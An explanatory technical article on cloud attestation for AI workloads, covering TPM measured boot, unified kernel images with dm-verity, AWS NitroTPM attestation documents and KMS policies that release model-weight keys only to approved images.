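# Attested cloud machines for AI workloads: measured boot, reproducible images and what they prove

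## Why would anyone want proof of what a rented computer is running?

Attestation is signed evidence of what software a machine booted, given to someone who does not control the machine. The technique dates from the early 2000s, when PC makers began to fit business computers with a small security chip. Cloud computing has made it more useful, because a company that rents a computer in someone else's data centre never sees the machine and has to take its condition on trust. Cloud providers now offer a virtual version of the chip with rented machines. In September 2025, Amazon's cloud division announced that customers of its EC2 rental service could check whether a machine had started from exactly the disk image they had built (AWS, 2025).

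A hospital might want a language model to summarise patient notes. It sends the notes over an encrypted connection to the model's developer, which runs the model on a machine rented from a cloud provider. The hospital cannot see what the developer's software does with the notes, and the developer cannot see what happens in the data centre underneath its rented machine. The cloud provider, if it keeps its promises, cannot see what either of them is doing. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives nearly the same example, in which a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine that it does not know to be in a good state.

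Encrypting the connection protects the notes only in transit, because the model has to work on readable text. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical for large models. The notes and the weights therefore sit unencrypted in one machine's memory, and several groups with different interests have power over that machine.

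### Who could read the notes

A cloud provider usually rents out a share of a physical computer. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that one computer (the host) can run several virtual machines, each with its own operating system and what appears to be its own processor, memory and disk. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and keeps them apart. Most of a virtual machine's instructions run directly on the physical processor. When an instruction could affect other virtual machines, such as by writing to a register that controls the processor, the hardware passes control to the hypervisor, which imitates a permitted result and returns control to the virtual machine. Each machine, physical or virtual, also has firmware, the built-in software that runs first at power-on and starts everything else.

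The cloud provider's operators, the people with administrative access, look after the host. In an ordinary design, the hypervisor relies on a privileged virtual machine with a general-purpose operating system to drive the disks and network cards, as it did on early EC2 hosts. Someone who controls that layer can read a customer's memory, copy the disk or start the machine with different software. AWS says commercial hypervisors typically give administrators full access, unlike its own Nitro System, the hardware cards, security chip and hypervisor that run current EC2 instances (Amazon's term for rented machines). According to AWS, Nitro hosts have no mechanism for anyone to log in or to read an instance's memory. AWS accepts that its engineers therefore cannot examine a subtle fault in place and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. These are AWS's claims about its own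 design, and a customer cannot confirm them by inspecting the host.

On an ordinary instance, the operators who work for the customer renting the machine have an administrator's login. They can use it to open any file, inspect the memory of a running program, install a tool that copies each patient note, or replace the model. They can also duplicate the machine or change its security settings through the provider's management interface, without logging in to the machine itself.

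The model developer's operators hold the weights and write the software that loads the model and answers requests. They decide what that software records, and they can ship an update that records more or quietly serve a cheaper model under the same name. In the hospital's case, the developer also rents the machine, so its staff have the customer's powers too. If the hospital rented the machine and the developer installed its model there, the developer would be exposed instead, because the hospital's administrators could copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends protected hardware for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, whose likely thieves include state-sponsored groups.

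Locking the cloud provider's staff out of a machine does not lock out the customer's staff. AWS's *Confidential computing* treats these as separate problems. It claims that every Nitro instance solves the first without changes to the customer's software, while the second requires the customer to isolate the sensitive part of the work from its own administrators. A hospital could therefore send its notes to a developer's rented machine that no Amazon employee can enter but a dozen of the developer's engineers can.

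A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area whose memory the surrounding system cannot read and whose contents can be attested. Hardware enforces the isolation and disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program run. Without attestation, the hospital would have only a promise that the isolation exists. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for genomics firms, online banks and AI services, where the company running the service knows which machines it uses but its customers have no cryptographic way to find out.

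### Hashes, signatures and the TPM

Attestation uses two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an entirely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given hash. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, recorded before it runs. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

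A machine could hash its own software, sign the result and send it off, but the software doing the hashing may be the software in doubt. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace the design of the security chip to this problem. By the late 1990s, malware that ran with the same privileges as an antivirus program could switch it off, and some malware had moved into firmware and bootloaders, which antivirus programs rarely checked. A reliable record of the software's state therefore had to be kept outside the memory that the software controls.

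That place is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements where software cannot rewrite them. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes its specification. The designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it passive. It only responds to commands, so other software has to hash each component and send it the result. Many TPMs are separate chips, but the specification also allows firmware and software versions, and a virtual TPM does the same job for a virtual machine.

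Inside the TPM are the Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), at least 24 of them in the PC version of the standard. Software cannot write a value into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to *extend* one, and the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines that operation by a single rule:

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || means that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end before hashing them. If a machine boots a component with measurement A and then one with measurement B, a register that began at zero ends at H(H(0 || A) || B).

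A toy hash, H, can illustrate the consequences. Every value has two digits, and H joins two values into one number, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by 97. In this example, the bootloader, the small program that finds and starts the operating system, has measurement 12, and the kernel, the operating system's core, has measurement 58.

| What boots | After the first extend | After the second extend |
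|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (12), then kernel (58) | 0012 gives 47 | 4758 gives 25 |
| Kernel (58), then bootloader (12) | 0058 gives 66 | 6612 gives 62 |
| Altered bootloader (13), then kernel (58) | 0013 gives 72 | 7258 gives 95 |

Measuring the same two components in the opposite order leaves 62 in the register instead of 25. An altered bootloader followed by the genuine kernel leaves 95. No command sets the register to 25, so an attacker who altered the bootloader would have to find a further measurement that changes 95 to 25. With the toy hash this is easy, since extending 95 with 11 gives 25. With SHA-256, a common hash function with 256-bit values, no known method is better than guessing, which would take around 2^256 attempts.

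The protection therefore depends on the strength of the hash function. The first widely used generation of TPMs relied on SHA-1. Osborn and Challener report that by 2013 cryptanalysts had cut the work of finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash from the intended 2^80 steps to about 2^61.5. TPM 2.0, the current generation, lets manufacturers change the hash function without redesigning everything around it.

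A restart returns the registers to their starting values, but the machine then measures its software again from the beginning. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) allows a few registers to be reset without a restart: PCR 16, PCR 23 and a group reserved for processors that can start a new chain of measurements while the machine is running. Anyone who wants to know how a machine booted has to check the other registers.

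Extending also saves space, because one short register can absorb any number of measurements. But the final value does not show which component changed, so software on the machine keeps a log of the individual measurements in ordinary storage. The log needs no special protection, because an outsider can repeat the extend operations from its entries, and the result will not match the register if someone has falsified an entry.

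### Measured boot and secure boot

Measured boot fills the registers. Starting from power-on, each piece of software hashes the next piece, extends a PCR with the result, and only then starts that piece. The firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. This order exposes the altered bootloader in the example. Once running, it can send the TPM a false measurement of the kernel, but it cannot remove its own measurement, which the firmware recorded before the bootloader started.

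Nothing measures the first code in the boot chain before it runs. Osborn and Challener say that this code should be completely write-protected, since anyone who could change it could send the TPM a full set of innocent-looking measurements. The Trusted Computing Group calls such components *roots of trust* and defines them as elements that must be trusted "because misbehavior is not detectable". The TPM's own storage and signing functions are also roots of trust. Certificates and expert evaluation can give grounds for confidence in a root of trust, which measurement cannot provide.

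People often confuse measured boot with secure boot. Under secure boot, the firmware checks each component's digital signature and, according to Chandrashekar's *Deep dive into NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot support in Amazon EC2*, halts the boot if the check fails. Measured boot doesn't halt anything, because the TPM specification allows a machine to enter any state, including an insecure one, and requires only that it report the state accurately.

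This difference is decisive for the hospital. Secure boot protects a machine's owner against tampering, but the owner chooses which signatures the firmware accepts, so a developer who wanted to copy patient notes could sign the copying software like any other. Secure boot alone also gives an outsider nothing to examine. Under measured boot the developer can still install the copying software, but doing so changes the values in the registers. Signatures are easier to maintain, because a verifier that checks them needs only a short list of signers, while one that checks hashes needs a list of every acceptable version, revised with each update. The two methods work well together, and many machines use both.

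Measured boot can also protect secrets on the machine itself through sealing. Software uses the TPM to lock a secret, typically the key to an encrypted disk, to particular PCR values. Chandrashekar gives the example of malware that overwrites part of the kernel. At the next boot the measurements differ, so the TPM keeps the key locked and the disk stays unreadable.

### How a stranger checks the record

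Remote attestation carries the contents of the registers to someone elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues give names to the parties. The *attester* is the machine that produces the evidence. The *verifier* is the person or service that checks the evidence against reference measurements, the values it expects to see, computed in advance from approved software. The *relying party* is whoever has a decision to make on the strength of the result. In the example the rented machine is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The hospital may act as its own verifier or appoint someone else. With a TPM the exchange runs as follows:

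1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Software on the machine passes the nonce to the TPM and asks for a *quote*. The TPM hashes the selected PCR values, combines the result with the nonce, and signs.
3. The machine returns the quote together with the PCR values, the log and the certificates for the signing key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the PCR values with the reference measurements.
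5. The hospital receives the result and decides whether to send the notes.

The nonce prevents the developer from recording a quote from a clean machine in January, changing the software in February and continuing to present January's quote. Software on the machine might also compose a false quote and ask the TPM to sign it as if it were ordinary data. The signing key is restricted to prevent this. Every genuine quote begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not use this key to sign outside data that begins the same way.

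The signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. Birkholz and colleagues call the party that supplies this assurance the *endorser*. For a physical TPM, the endorser is usually the manufacturer, which issues a certificate for a key inside the chip. Trust in the quote's signing key depends on that certificate. The verifier also needs a source for the reference measurements. If the developer both supplies them and runs the verifier, the hospital learns little, because it is still taking the developer's word. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise note that a data owner who cannot check the workload independently still has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud provider.

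Two arrangements are common when the verifier is a separate service. The relying party can send the machine's evidence to the verifier and wait for an answer, as an employer does with a background check. Or the machine can get a result from the verifier once and show it to many relying parties, like a passport. The second arrangement suits a developer with hundreds of hospitals as customers, though every hospital must then accept the same verifier.

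The relying party can also be the developer. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that installs an encrypted model on devices it does not control and releases the decryption key only after a device passes attestation. A cloud service can enforce the same condition automatically. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the company's key management service uses a key only if the request includes measurements that match the key's policy.

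### What booted, who can reach it, and who vouches for the report

A successful check shows most directly what software the machine booted, and is less direct evidence on other questions. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* notes that an instance's measurements reflect its initial boot state, so they stay the same if an intruder exploits a flaw in the running program an hour later. A machine will also pass if its approved image contains a program that copies patient notes to a third party, because the measurements identify the software but don't show whether it is safe.

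No register lists the people who can access the machine, so a verifier has to infer this from the software. If the image contains no login service and no other way in, and the measurements match that image, then the customer's own administrators cannot log in. AWS says an instance's owner can prove this to a third party, but is responsible for building the image accordingly. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* lists what that involves, beginning with removing all interactive access. The inference covers only the inside of the virtual machine. Whether the cloud provider's staff can read its memory from the host depends on the hypervisor and the hardware, which the customer's image does not include.

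Relying on the report means trusting whoever signs it. A virtual TPM is part of the cloud provider's own system. On EC2 it is called NitroTPM, and according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the Nitro Hypervisor signs the record it produces. Rezabek and colleagues note that a virtual TPM's security depends on the hypervisor beneath it, and that a compromised host can undermine it. A hospital that accepts such a report is relying on Amazon to describe its own machine truthfully. With a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the hypervisor, the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The hospital then relies on Intel or AMD for the report, but it must still trust whoever has physical custody of the machine, because the manufacturer's signature doesn't show where the processor is installed or who can open the case.

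## How can a few hashes stand for an entire machine image?

An EC2 instance can report the values of 18 registers, each 48 bytes long. AWS uses three of them, PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12, to show that an instance started from an approved machine image (AMI), which supplies its initial disk contents. The disk may hold gigabytes of programs, libraries and settings. The three values can cover all of it only if any change to a file either alters a register or stops the machine from reading that file, and most Linux images don't meet this condition.

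### What an ordinary image leaves unmeasured

Customers enable NitroTPM when they register an AMI. According to AWS's *Enable a Linux AMI for NitroTPM*, they cannot add it to that AMI later. Enabling it gives each instance a set of registers but doesn't change what the image's software sends to them.

On a typical Linux machine, the firmware starts a small signed program named shim, and shim starts the bootloader, GRUB. GRUB loads the kernel together with an initrd, a small first-stage file system that the kernel unpacks into memory. Programs in the initrd then mount the root file system, which holds everything else, including the system's services and libraries and, in the hospital's case, the program that runs the model. According to *Brave New Trusted Boot World*, an article on Linux boot security, these machines typically measure no programs outside the kernel, except any that a kernel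 feature called IMA covers.

The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists the registers each Linux component uses, confirms that the measurements stop early. GRUB extends PCR8 with its commands and the kernel's boot parameters, and PCR9 with each file it reads, including the kernel. Suppose one of the developer's engineers edits the model program on such an image so that it saves a copy of every patient note. The firmware, GRUB, the kernel and the initrd don't change, so the registers end at the same values and the hospital's check still passes.

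IMA, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, can narrow this gap by hashing files as programs open them and extending PCR10 with each hash. But a busy system opens files in a slightly different order at each boot, so the final value varies. The hospital would have to check every entry in IMA's log. That may be acceptable to an auditor, but AWS's key management service compares exact register values, so it needs values that are the same at every boot.

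The initrd causes a similar difficulty. *Towards Secure Unified Kernel Images for Generic Linux Distributions and Everyone Else* (Poettering, 2022) describes how, in nearly all major distributions, the vendor built and signed the kernel, but each machine generated its own unsigned initrd, which mixed code with configuration. A verifier can therefore hardly calculate the initrd's hash in advance.

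Secure Boot wouldn't stop the altered model program from running either. AWS's *UEFI Secure Boot on AL2023* (2026) explains that on Amazon Linux 2023, Secure Boot covers only the bootloader and kernel-level code, and that it is off by default in the standard images. Canonical's *Use UEFI Secure Boot and TPM on Ubuntu-based EC2 instances* describes the same default for Ubuntu. Even with Secure Boot on, nothing checks the model program's signature, because it is an ordinary program on the root file system.

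### From the firmware to the root hash

The builder of an attestable AMI packs everything needed for booting into one file, along with a hash that depends on every block of the root file system.

The file is a unified kernel image (UKI). It holds the Linux kernel, the initrd and the boot parameters, each in its own section, along with a short program called a stub that runs first. The boot parameters, also known as the kernel command line, are a line of text with instructions such as which disk to use and which security features to switch on. In an attestable AMI they also carry the root hash for dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of hashes when the kernel reads the block. The boot then runs as follows:

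1. The firmware hashes the whole UKI, extends PCR4 with the result and starts the stub.
2. The stub passes the initrd and the command line to the kernel.
3. Programs in the initrd take the root hash from the command line and set up dm-verity over the partition that holds the root file system.
4. The machine mounts the root file system through dm-verity, and from then on the kernel checks every block that it reads from there.

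PCR4 therefore covers the kernel, the initrd and the command line directly, and the rest of the system through the root hash. Of these three, only the kernel is required in a UKI, according to the manual for systemd, the Linux project that supplies the stub. A UKI without a fixed command line would not give the same assurance, so the builder has to include one.

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes the same combination of UKI and dm-verity outside Amazon's platform, on Intel TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. TDX's registers have different names but follow the same extend rule. The UKI is measured into one register, and the hardware measures the firmware into another when it creates the virtual machine. On EC2, by contrast, PCR0 and PCR1, the registers for the earliest boot code, hold constant values,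 so a customer can check the chain only from the UKI onward.

### One changed byte

A tree of hashes lets the kernel check one disk block at a time. Hashing the entire disk at every boot would be slow and would miss any change made afterwards.

Take a root file system of 8 GiB, divided into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). It has 2,097,152 data blocks. With SHA-256 each hash takes 32 bytes, so one 4 KiB block has room for 128 hashes. The tree therefore shrinks by a factor of 128 at each level:

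| Level | Number of blocks | Contents of each block |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,097,152 | 4,096 bytes of the file system |
| First hash level | 16,384 | Hashes of 128 data blocks |
| Second hash level | 128 | Hashes of 128 first-level blocks |
| Top | 1 | Hashes of all 128 second-level blocks |

The hash of the top block is the root hash, 32 bytes that depend on the whole file system. In the current format, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, the kernel puts a fixed value called a salt in front of each block before hashing it, so the root hash is H(salt || top block). The tree takes up 16,513 blocks, or about 64.5 MiB, less than one per cent of the size of the data it protects. It can be stored on the same disk without separate protection, because the kernel checks the tree as well as the data.

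Suppose the engineer changes one byte of the model program in data block 1,000,000, counting from zero. The hash of that block is stored in first-level block 7,812. When the kernel next reads the data block from the disk, it calculates a hash that doesn't match the stored one, and the read fails.

The engineer could replace the stored hash with the new one, but that changes block 7,812, which then no longer matches its own hash in second-level block 61. Correcting block 61 produces a mismatch with the top block, and correcting the top block produces a mismatch with the root hash. Any of these mismatches causes a read error. The root hash is on the command line inside the UKI. If the engineer edits that too, the disk is consistent again and the machine boots normally, but the firmware hashes a different UKI, so PCR4 has a different value.

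Reading an unaltered data block takes at most four hash calculations, one for the block itself and one for each level above it. It usually takes fewer, because the kernel can keep verified hash blocks in memory.

A matching PCR4 shows that the machine booted a kernel that rejects altered disk blocks. It does not prove that the disk is intact when the machine sends its report, because an instance with an altered data block can boot and return all the right values if nothing has tried to read that block yet. The kernel's check is enough for the hospital, because the altered part of the program cannot run.

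This depends on how the builder configured dm-verity. With the `ignore_corruption` option, the kernel logs a bad block but still delivers it. The `check_at_most_once` option saves processor time by checking a data block only on its first read, so it misses changes that someone makes to the disk while the machine is running. If the builder set either option inside the UKI, PCR4 covers that setting too, but the hospital learns of it only by examining the approved image.

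### Why PCR4 needs PCR12 beside it

Boot parameters can come from the firmware as well as from the command line inside the UKI, because the firmware can pass parameters to a program it starts. It keeps them in a variable store separate from the disk, and on EC2 the owner of an AMI can supply that store's contents when registering the image.

This left a vulnerability in the first version of Amazon's measuring tool. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025), a machine with Secure Boot off adds any parameters it receives from outside to the UKI's own. Someone with sufficient rights in the customer's AWS account could store a boot variable whose parameters turn off the check on the root file system, without changing the UKI or PCR4.

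KIWI NG's *Image Description Elements*, the manual for the open-source tool that builds Amazon's sample image, lists a parameter that could serve this purpose. It passes options to dm-verity at boot, including `ignore-corruption`, which the manual reserves for debugging. If an image accepts the parameter, the engineer could change data block 1,000,000, leave the hash tree and the UKI unchanged, and add this option through the variable store. The kernel would log the mismatch but still run the altered program, and the hospital would see the PCR4 value it expected.

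The stub extends PCR12 with any command line that comes from outside the UKI. If none does, the register keeps its starting value of zero. A verifier should therefore require PCR12 to be zero, and any added parameter, even a harmless one, makes the check fail. The tracing experiments in *TPMSpy* (2026) fit this expectation. When Fedora 43 started from a UKI with default parameters, the bootloader made no command-line measurement in PCR12.

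Amazon released version 1.0.0 of the tool on 22 October 2025 and version 1.1.0 on 1 December, according to Lib.rs' *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute* (2025). The newer version adds the zero value for PCR12 to its output. The advisory, rated medium severity, followed on 5 December. It also listed two workarounds for customers who could not upgrade at once. They could add the PCR12 value by hand, or use Secure Boot and check PCR7. With Secure Boot on, the stub ignores outside parameters if the UKI has its own command line.

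The three registers thus have different jobs:

| Register | What it records | What a verifier expects |
|---|---|---|
| PCR4 | The programs that the firmware starts, here the UKI | The value calculated from the approved UKI |
| PCR12 | Boot parameters from outside the UKI | Zero, when checked together with PCR4 |
| PCR7 | The Secure Boot policy: whether it is on, and which certificates the firmware accepts | The value calculated from the approved certificates |

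PCR7 shows that the firmware would start only programs signed under the approved policy, but it does not identify a particular image. Its value can therefore stay the same when the builder signs a new UKI with the same certificate. This makes it convenient for key policies that have to outlast an update, though the verifier then relies on whoever holds the signing key.

Confidential virtual machines also need their kernel command line measured, because otherwise the host could change it unnoticed. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on building software inside such machines, notes that a boot parameter can change security features or the first program that runs without altering the kernel. On EC2, the advisory addressed the risk from the customer's own account operators.

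A UKI can contain several profiles, such as one for normal use and one that performs a factory reset. PCR4 is the same whichever profile starts, but the stub records the choice in PCR12 unless it is profile zero, the default. The stub also extends PCR12 with credentials and configuration files that it finds next to the UKI on the boot partition, which dm-verity does not protect.

System extensions, which are images that add programs to the initrd, go into PCR13 instead. Amazon's three registers do not include PCR13, and systemd's manual is inconsistent about whether extensions also reach PCR4. A cautious verifier can also check PCR13, which the instance reports. The danger is small if the initrd accepts only signed extensions or none.

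Updates to systemd can also make PCR values differ from the expected ones. The UAPI Group's registry lists a service that extends PCRs 0 to 7, 9 and 12 to 14 with a fixed text as soon as ordinary programs can use the TPM. On an image that runs this service, PCR12 would no longer be zero, so a verifier using Amazon's value would reject a genuine machine. That is inconvenient, but safer than accepting an altered one.

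### What the machine may write, and what a restart erases

A running Linux system constantly writes to its logs, temporary files and network settings, but dm-verity only supports reading. Amazon's sample image therefore stores its root file system in erofs (Enhanced Read-Only File System). The Linux kernel documentation's *EROFS* describes the format's purpose as images that stay bit-for-bit identical on every machine, with any writes redirected to another file system. Someone could still attach the disk to another machine and edit it there, but dm-verity would detect the change.

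AWS's *Sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* specifies an overlay for writes, a temporary file system in memory on top of the read-only one. If a program changes a settings file in `/etc`, the kernel copies the file into memory and changes the copy. Programs that open the file afterwards get the changed version, while the blocks on disk stay the same. Directories such as `/run` and `/var` work the same way.

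Each restart erases the overlay, which returns the machine to the approved files but also deletes its logs and anything else stored there. The customer has to save whatever should survive to another disk or send it over the network. Between restarts, dm-verity does not check files in the overlay, so an intruder could change the machine's settings there.

AWS warns that a software change that survives a restart will alter the measurements, and the instance will lose access to keys that depend on them. A kernel update does this because it writes a new UKI, which the firmware measures at the next boot. Properly updating a program on the root file system has the same effect, because the new contents need a new hash tree and root hash, and therefore a new UKI. If someone instead writes directly to the protected blocks, PCR4 still matches, but the kernel will not read the altered blocks and the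 machine may not finish booting.

AWS's warning doesn't hold for every image, though. KIWI NG's ordinary overlay keeps its writes on a separate disk partition, outside the hash tree. An altered program on that partition would hide the approved one at every boot, but PCR4 wouldn't change and dm-verity wouldn't report an error. A boot parameter moves this overlay into memory, where by default it can fill up to half of the machine's RAM. The security claim therefore holds only if the overlay is in memory, and the hospital needs to confirm that the approved image keeps it there.

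### Calculating the expected values

The builder can calculate the reference measurements before any instance starts, because all the inputs are known by the end of the build. Amazon's recipe for Amazon Linux 2023 does this automatically with KIWI NG. The recipe is an XML file that specifies the base system, the software packages, the kernel configuration and the scripts to run. The sample version leaves out the usual ways of logging in.

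Building the image requires an EC2 instance with at least 12 GB of storage, a few tools and one command, according to AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description*. KIWI NG first installs the packages. It then copies in the customer's files from a designated directory, overwriting any files with the same names, as AWS's *Customize the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description for your workload* explains. The customer can add the model program at either step. Both steps come before the hashing, so the measurements cover the program.

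The remaining steps have to follow a fixed order. The build must finalize the file system before calculating its root hash, and then put that hash into the UKI. The UKI must also be outside the file system it protects, because otherwise it would have to contain a hash that depends on its own contents.

*nixos/repart-verity-store* (WilliButz), a module for the Linux distribution NixOS, follows the same order. It builds the protected partition first, embeds the partition's root hash in a UKI and then places the UKI on the boot partition. Finally, a script checks that the UKI matches the partition built in the first step. If a second build of the partition had come out slightly different, the UKI would contain the wrong root hash.

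In Amazon's recipe, KIWI NG runs a script named `edit_boot_install.sh` immediately after it installs the bootloader. The script opens the finished disk image, finds the UKI and passes it to `nitro-tpm-pcr-compute`. This tool calculates the values the registers will hold after a boot, following the Trusted Computing Group's firmware specification. For PCR4 it needs only the UKI, not the 8 GiB of data, because the root hash stands for that data. To calculate PCR7 for Secure Boot, the builder also supplies the list of accepted certificates and the keys that control changes to it.

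The script saves the SHA-384 values for PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 in `pcr_measurements.json`, next to the disk image. The builder then uploads the image to Amazon's storage service as a snapshot and registers the snapshot as an AMI, with UEFI firmware and TPM 2.0 support switched on.

The hospital can check the developer's figures itself. If it receives the UKI, it can run the tool and get the same PCR4 value, and if it also receives the disk image, it can recalculate the root hash. Connecting the UKI or the disk image to source code is harder and requires a build that other people can repeat.

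## How does an EC2 instance give evidence that an outsider can check?

Reference measurements describe an image on disk. To check whether a running instance started from that image, the hospital needs the instance's PCR values in a form that the developer who rents the instance cannot forge. NitroTPM, which holds these values, has been available since 2022, according to a timeline from AWS (2026). In September 2025, Amazon added the attestation document, a signed record that contains the PCR values and the certificates for checking the signature.

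### Requesting the document

When the hospital acts as its own verifier, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the instance a fresh nonce.
2. A program on the instance generates an RSA key pair and keeps the private key in memory.
3. The program runs Amazon's command-line tool `nitro-tpm-attest` and gives it the nonce and the public key.
4. The Nitro Hypervisor signs a document that contains both, along with the current PCR values.
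5. The instance sends the document to the verifier, which checks it.

The tool also accepts a third item, user data, for anything else the two sides want signed. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists all three as optional, so the hospital has to reject a document that lacks its nonce, even if the signature is genuine.

The document is in CBOR, a compact binary format with named fields, much like JSON. A wrapper in a related format, COSE, adds the signature and identifies the algorithm, ECDSA with SHA-384. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* specifies these fields:

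| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `module_id` | Identifier of the Nitro Hypervisor that issued the document |
| `timestamp` | Time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| `digest` | The hash function behind the register values, SHA-384 |
| `nitrotpm_pcrs` | The registers' numbers and their values at that time |
| `certificate` | Certificate for the key that signed the document |
| `cabundle` | Certificates that link this one to Amazon's root certificate |
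| `public_key` | Optional: a key to which the recipient can encrypt its reply |
| `user_data` | Optional: other data that the instance wants signed |
| `nonce` | Optional: the verifier's random number |

### What each check prevents

The verifier first builds a chain from the signing certificate, through the intermediate ones in `cabundle`, to Amazon's root. A dishonest developer could create its own root certificate, sign a false document containing the right PCR values and put a matching chain in `cabundle`. Every signature in that chain would be valid, so the hospital must obtain Amazon's root certificate separately and compare its hash with the published fingerprint, as the security firm Trail of Bits advises in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024).

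The verifier also confirms that no certificate in the chain has expired. AWS tells verifiers to switch off the usual check for revoked certificates, so they can't learn through this procedure that Amazon has withdrawn one early. If someone stole a signing key, verifiers following this procedure could keep accepting its signatures until its certificate expired.

Checking the document's signature prevents the developer from replacing an altered image's PCR4 value with the approved one in a genuine document. Comparing the PCR values with the reference measurements detects a genuine document from an instance that booted something other than the approved image. Checking the nonce rules out an old document from a machine that has since changed.

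A relay attack can pass all these checks. Suppose the developer runs one approved instance and one altered instance that copies patient notes. The altered instance receives the hospital's nonce, forwards it to the approved instance and returns the approved instance's document. The signature, nonce and PCR values are all correct. The hospital can defeat this attack by encrypting the notes to the public key in the document, because only the approved instance has the private key.

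This protection depends on what the approved image does. Software can put any public key in the document, and the signature doesn't prove who holds the matching private key. If a program in the approved image requested documents for keys that outsiders sent it, the altered instance could send it a key of its own and read the notes. The hospital has to check the image's contents to confirm that the program submits only keys it generated.

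### Releasing the key to a model's weights

Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS), which stores cryptographic keys and controls their use, can act as the verifier when the goal is to release a key. Suppose the hospital rents the instance so that patient notes stay in its own AWS account. The developer supplies the model and now wants the model's weights to be readable only on an approved image that gives the hospital's administrators no way to log in.

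In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Amazon engineers demonstrated this arrangement with Mistral 7B, a language model stored in a file of about 4 GB. KMS encrypts at most 4,096 bytes at a time, so the engineers used envelope encryption. KMS generates a data key and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under a key that never leaves KMS. The developer encrypts the weights with the readable copy, deletes that copy, and publishes the encrypted weights with the encrypted data key. Anyone who can get KMS to decrypt the data key can read the weights.

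The developer controls this through the key policy, the set of rules that KMS applies to each request for a key. The following statement adapts an example from AWS to the hospital's case, with the long values shortened:

```json
{
  "Sid": "WeightsForApprovedImage",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222233334444:role/HospitalModel"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
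  "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "5e81...c07d",
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "0000...0000"
  }}
}
```

The `Principal` line limits the permission to one role, a named set of permissions that the hospital assigns to the instance. The two entries under `Condition` are condition keys, and both must match the values that the developer's build supplies. A third condition key, `NitroTPMPCR7`, covers the Secure Boot policy.

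At startup, the instance generates a key pair, requests a document containing the public key, and attaches the document to a `Decrypt` request. KMS checks the document and compares the registers with the policy. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and, according to AWS, encrypts it with the public key from the document before returning it. The instance recovers the data key with its private key and then decrypts the weights.

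If a hospital administrator tries to use the same role from an ordinary machine, the request has no attestation document, and AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* states that KMS then denies permission. A document from an altered image fails the PCR4 check, and one from an approved image with an added boot parameter fails the PCR12 check. If the administrator intercepts a genuine document and submits it, KMS may accept the request, but the administrator cannot decrypt the reply.

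KMS ignores the document's nonce. It relies on the timestamp instead and accepts documents up to five minutes old, according to *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (Trail of Bits, 2026). Nothing ties a document to a particular request, so during that time someone with a copy can attach it to other requests. The attacker can't read the replies but could feed them to the attested program in an unexpected order to try to confuse it.

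Encrypting the reply also doesn't prove that KMS wrote it. Anyone who has seen the document knows the public key and can encrypt a false data key to it. Trail of Bits recommends that the attested software open the encrypted connection to KMS itself and accept only certificates issued by an authority whose own certificate is built into the image. It also recommends building in the KMS key's full identifier and checking it in each reply. Without these precautions, an attacker who controlled the network and the storage could replace both the data key and the weights. The developer's weights would stay secret, but the hospital would be using a different model.

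### Other ways to the same key

The statement above protects the weights only if no other part of the policy allows decryption. If a key's creator doesn't write a policy, KMS applies a default one. AWS warns that this default gives the owner's account full access to the key, including `Decrypt`, and lets the account's administrators grant that access to others through their own permission settings. If the developer adds the attestation statement but keeps the default statement, an employee with suitable permissions can decrypt the data key from a laptop.

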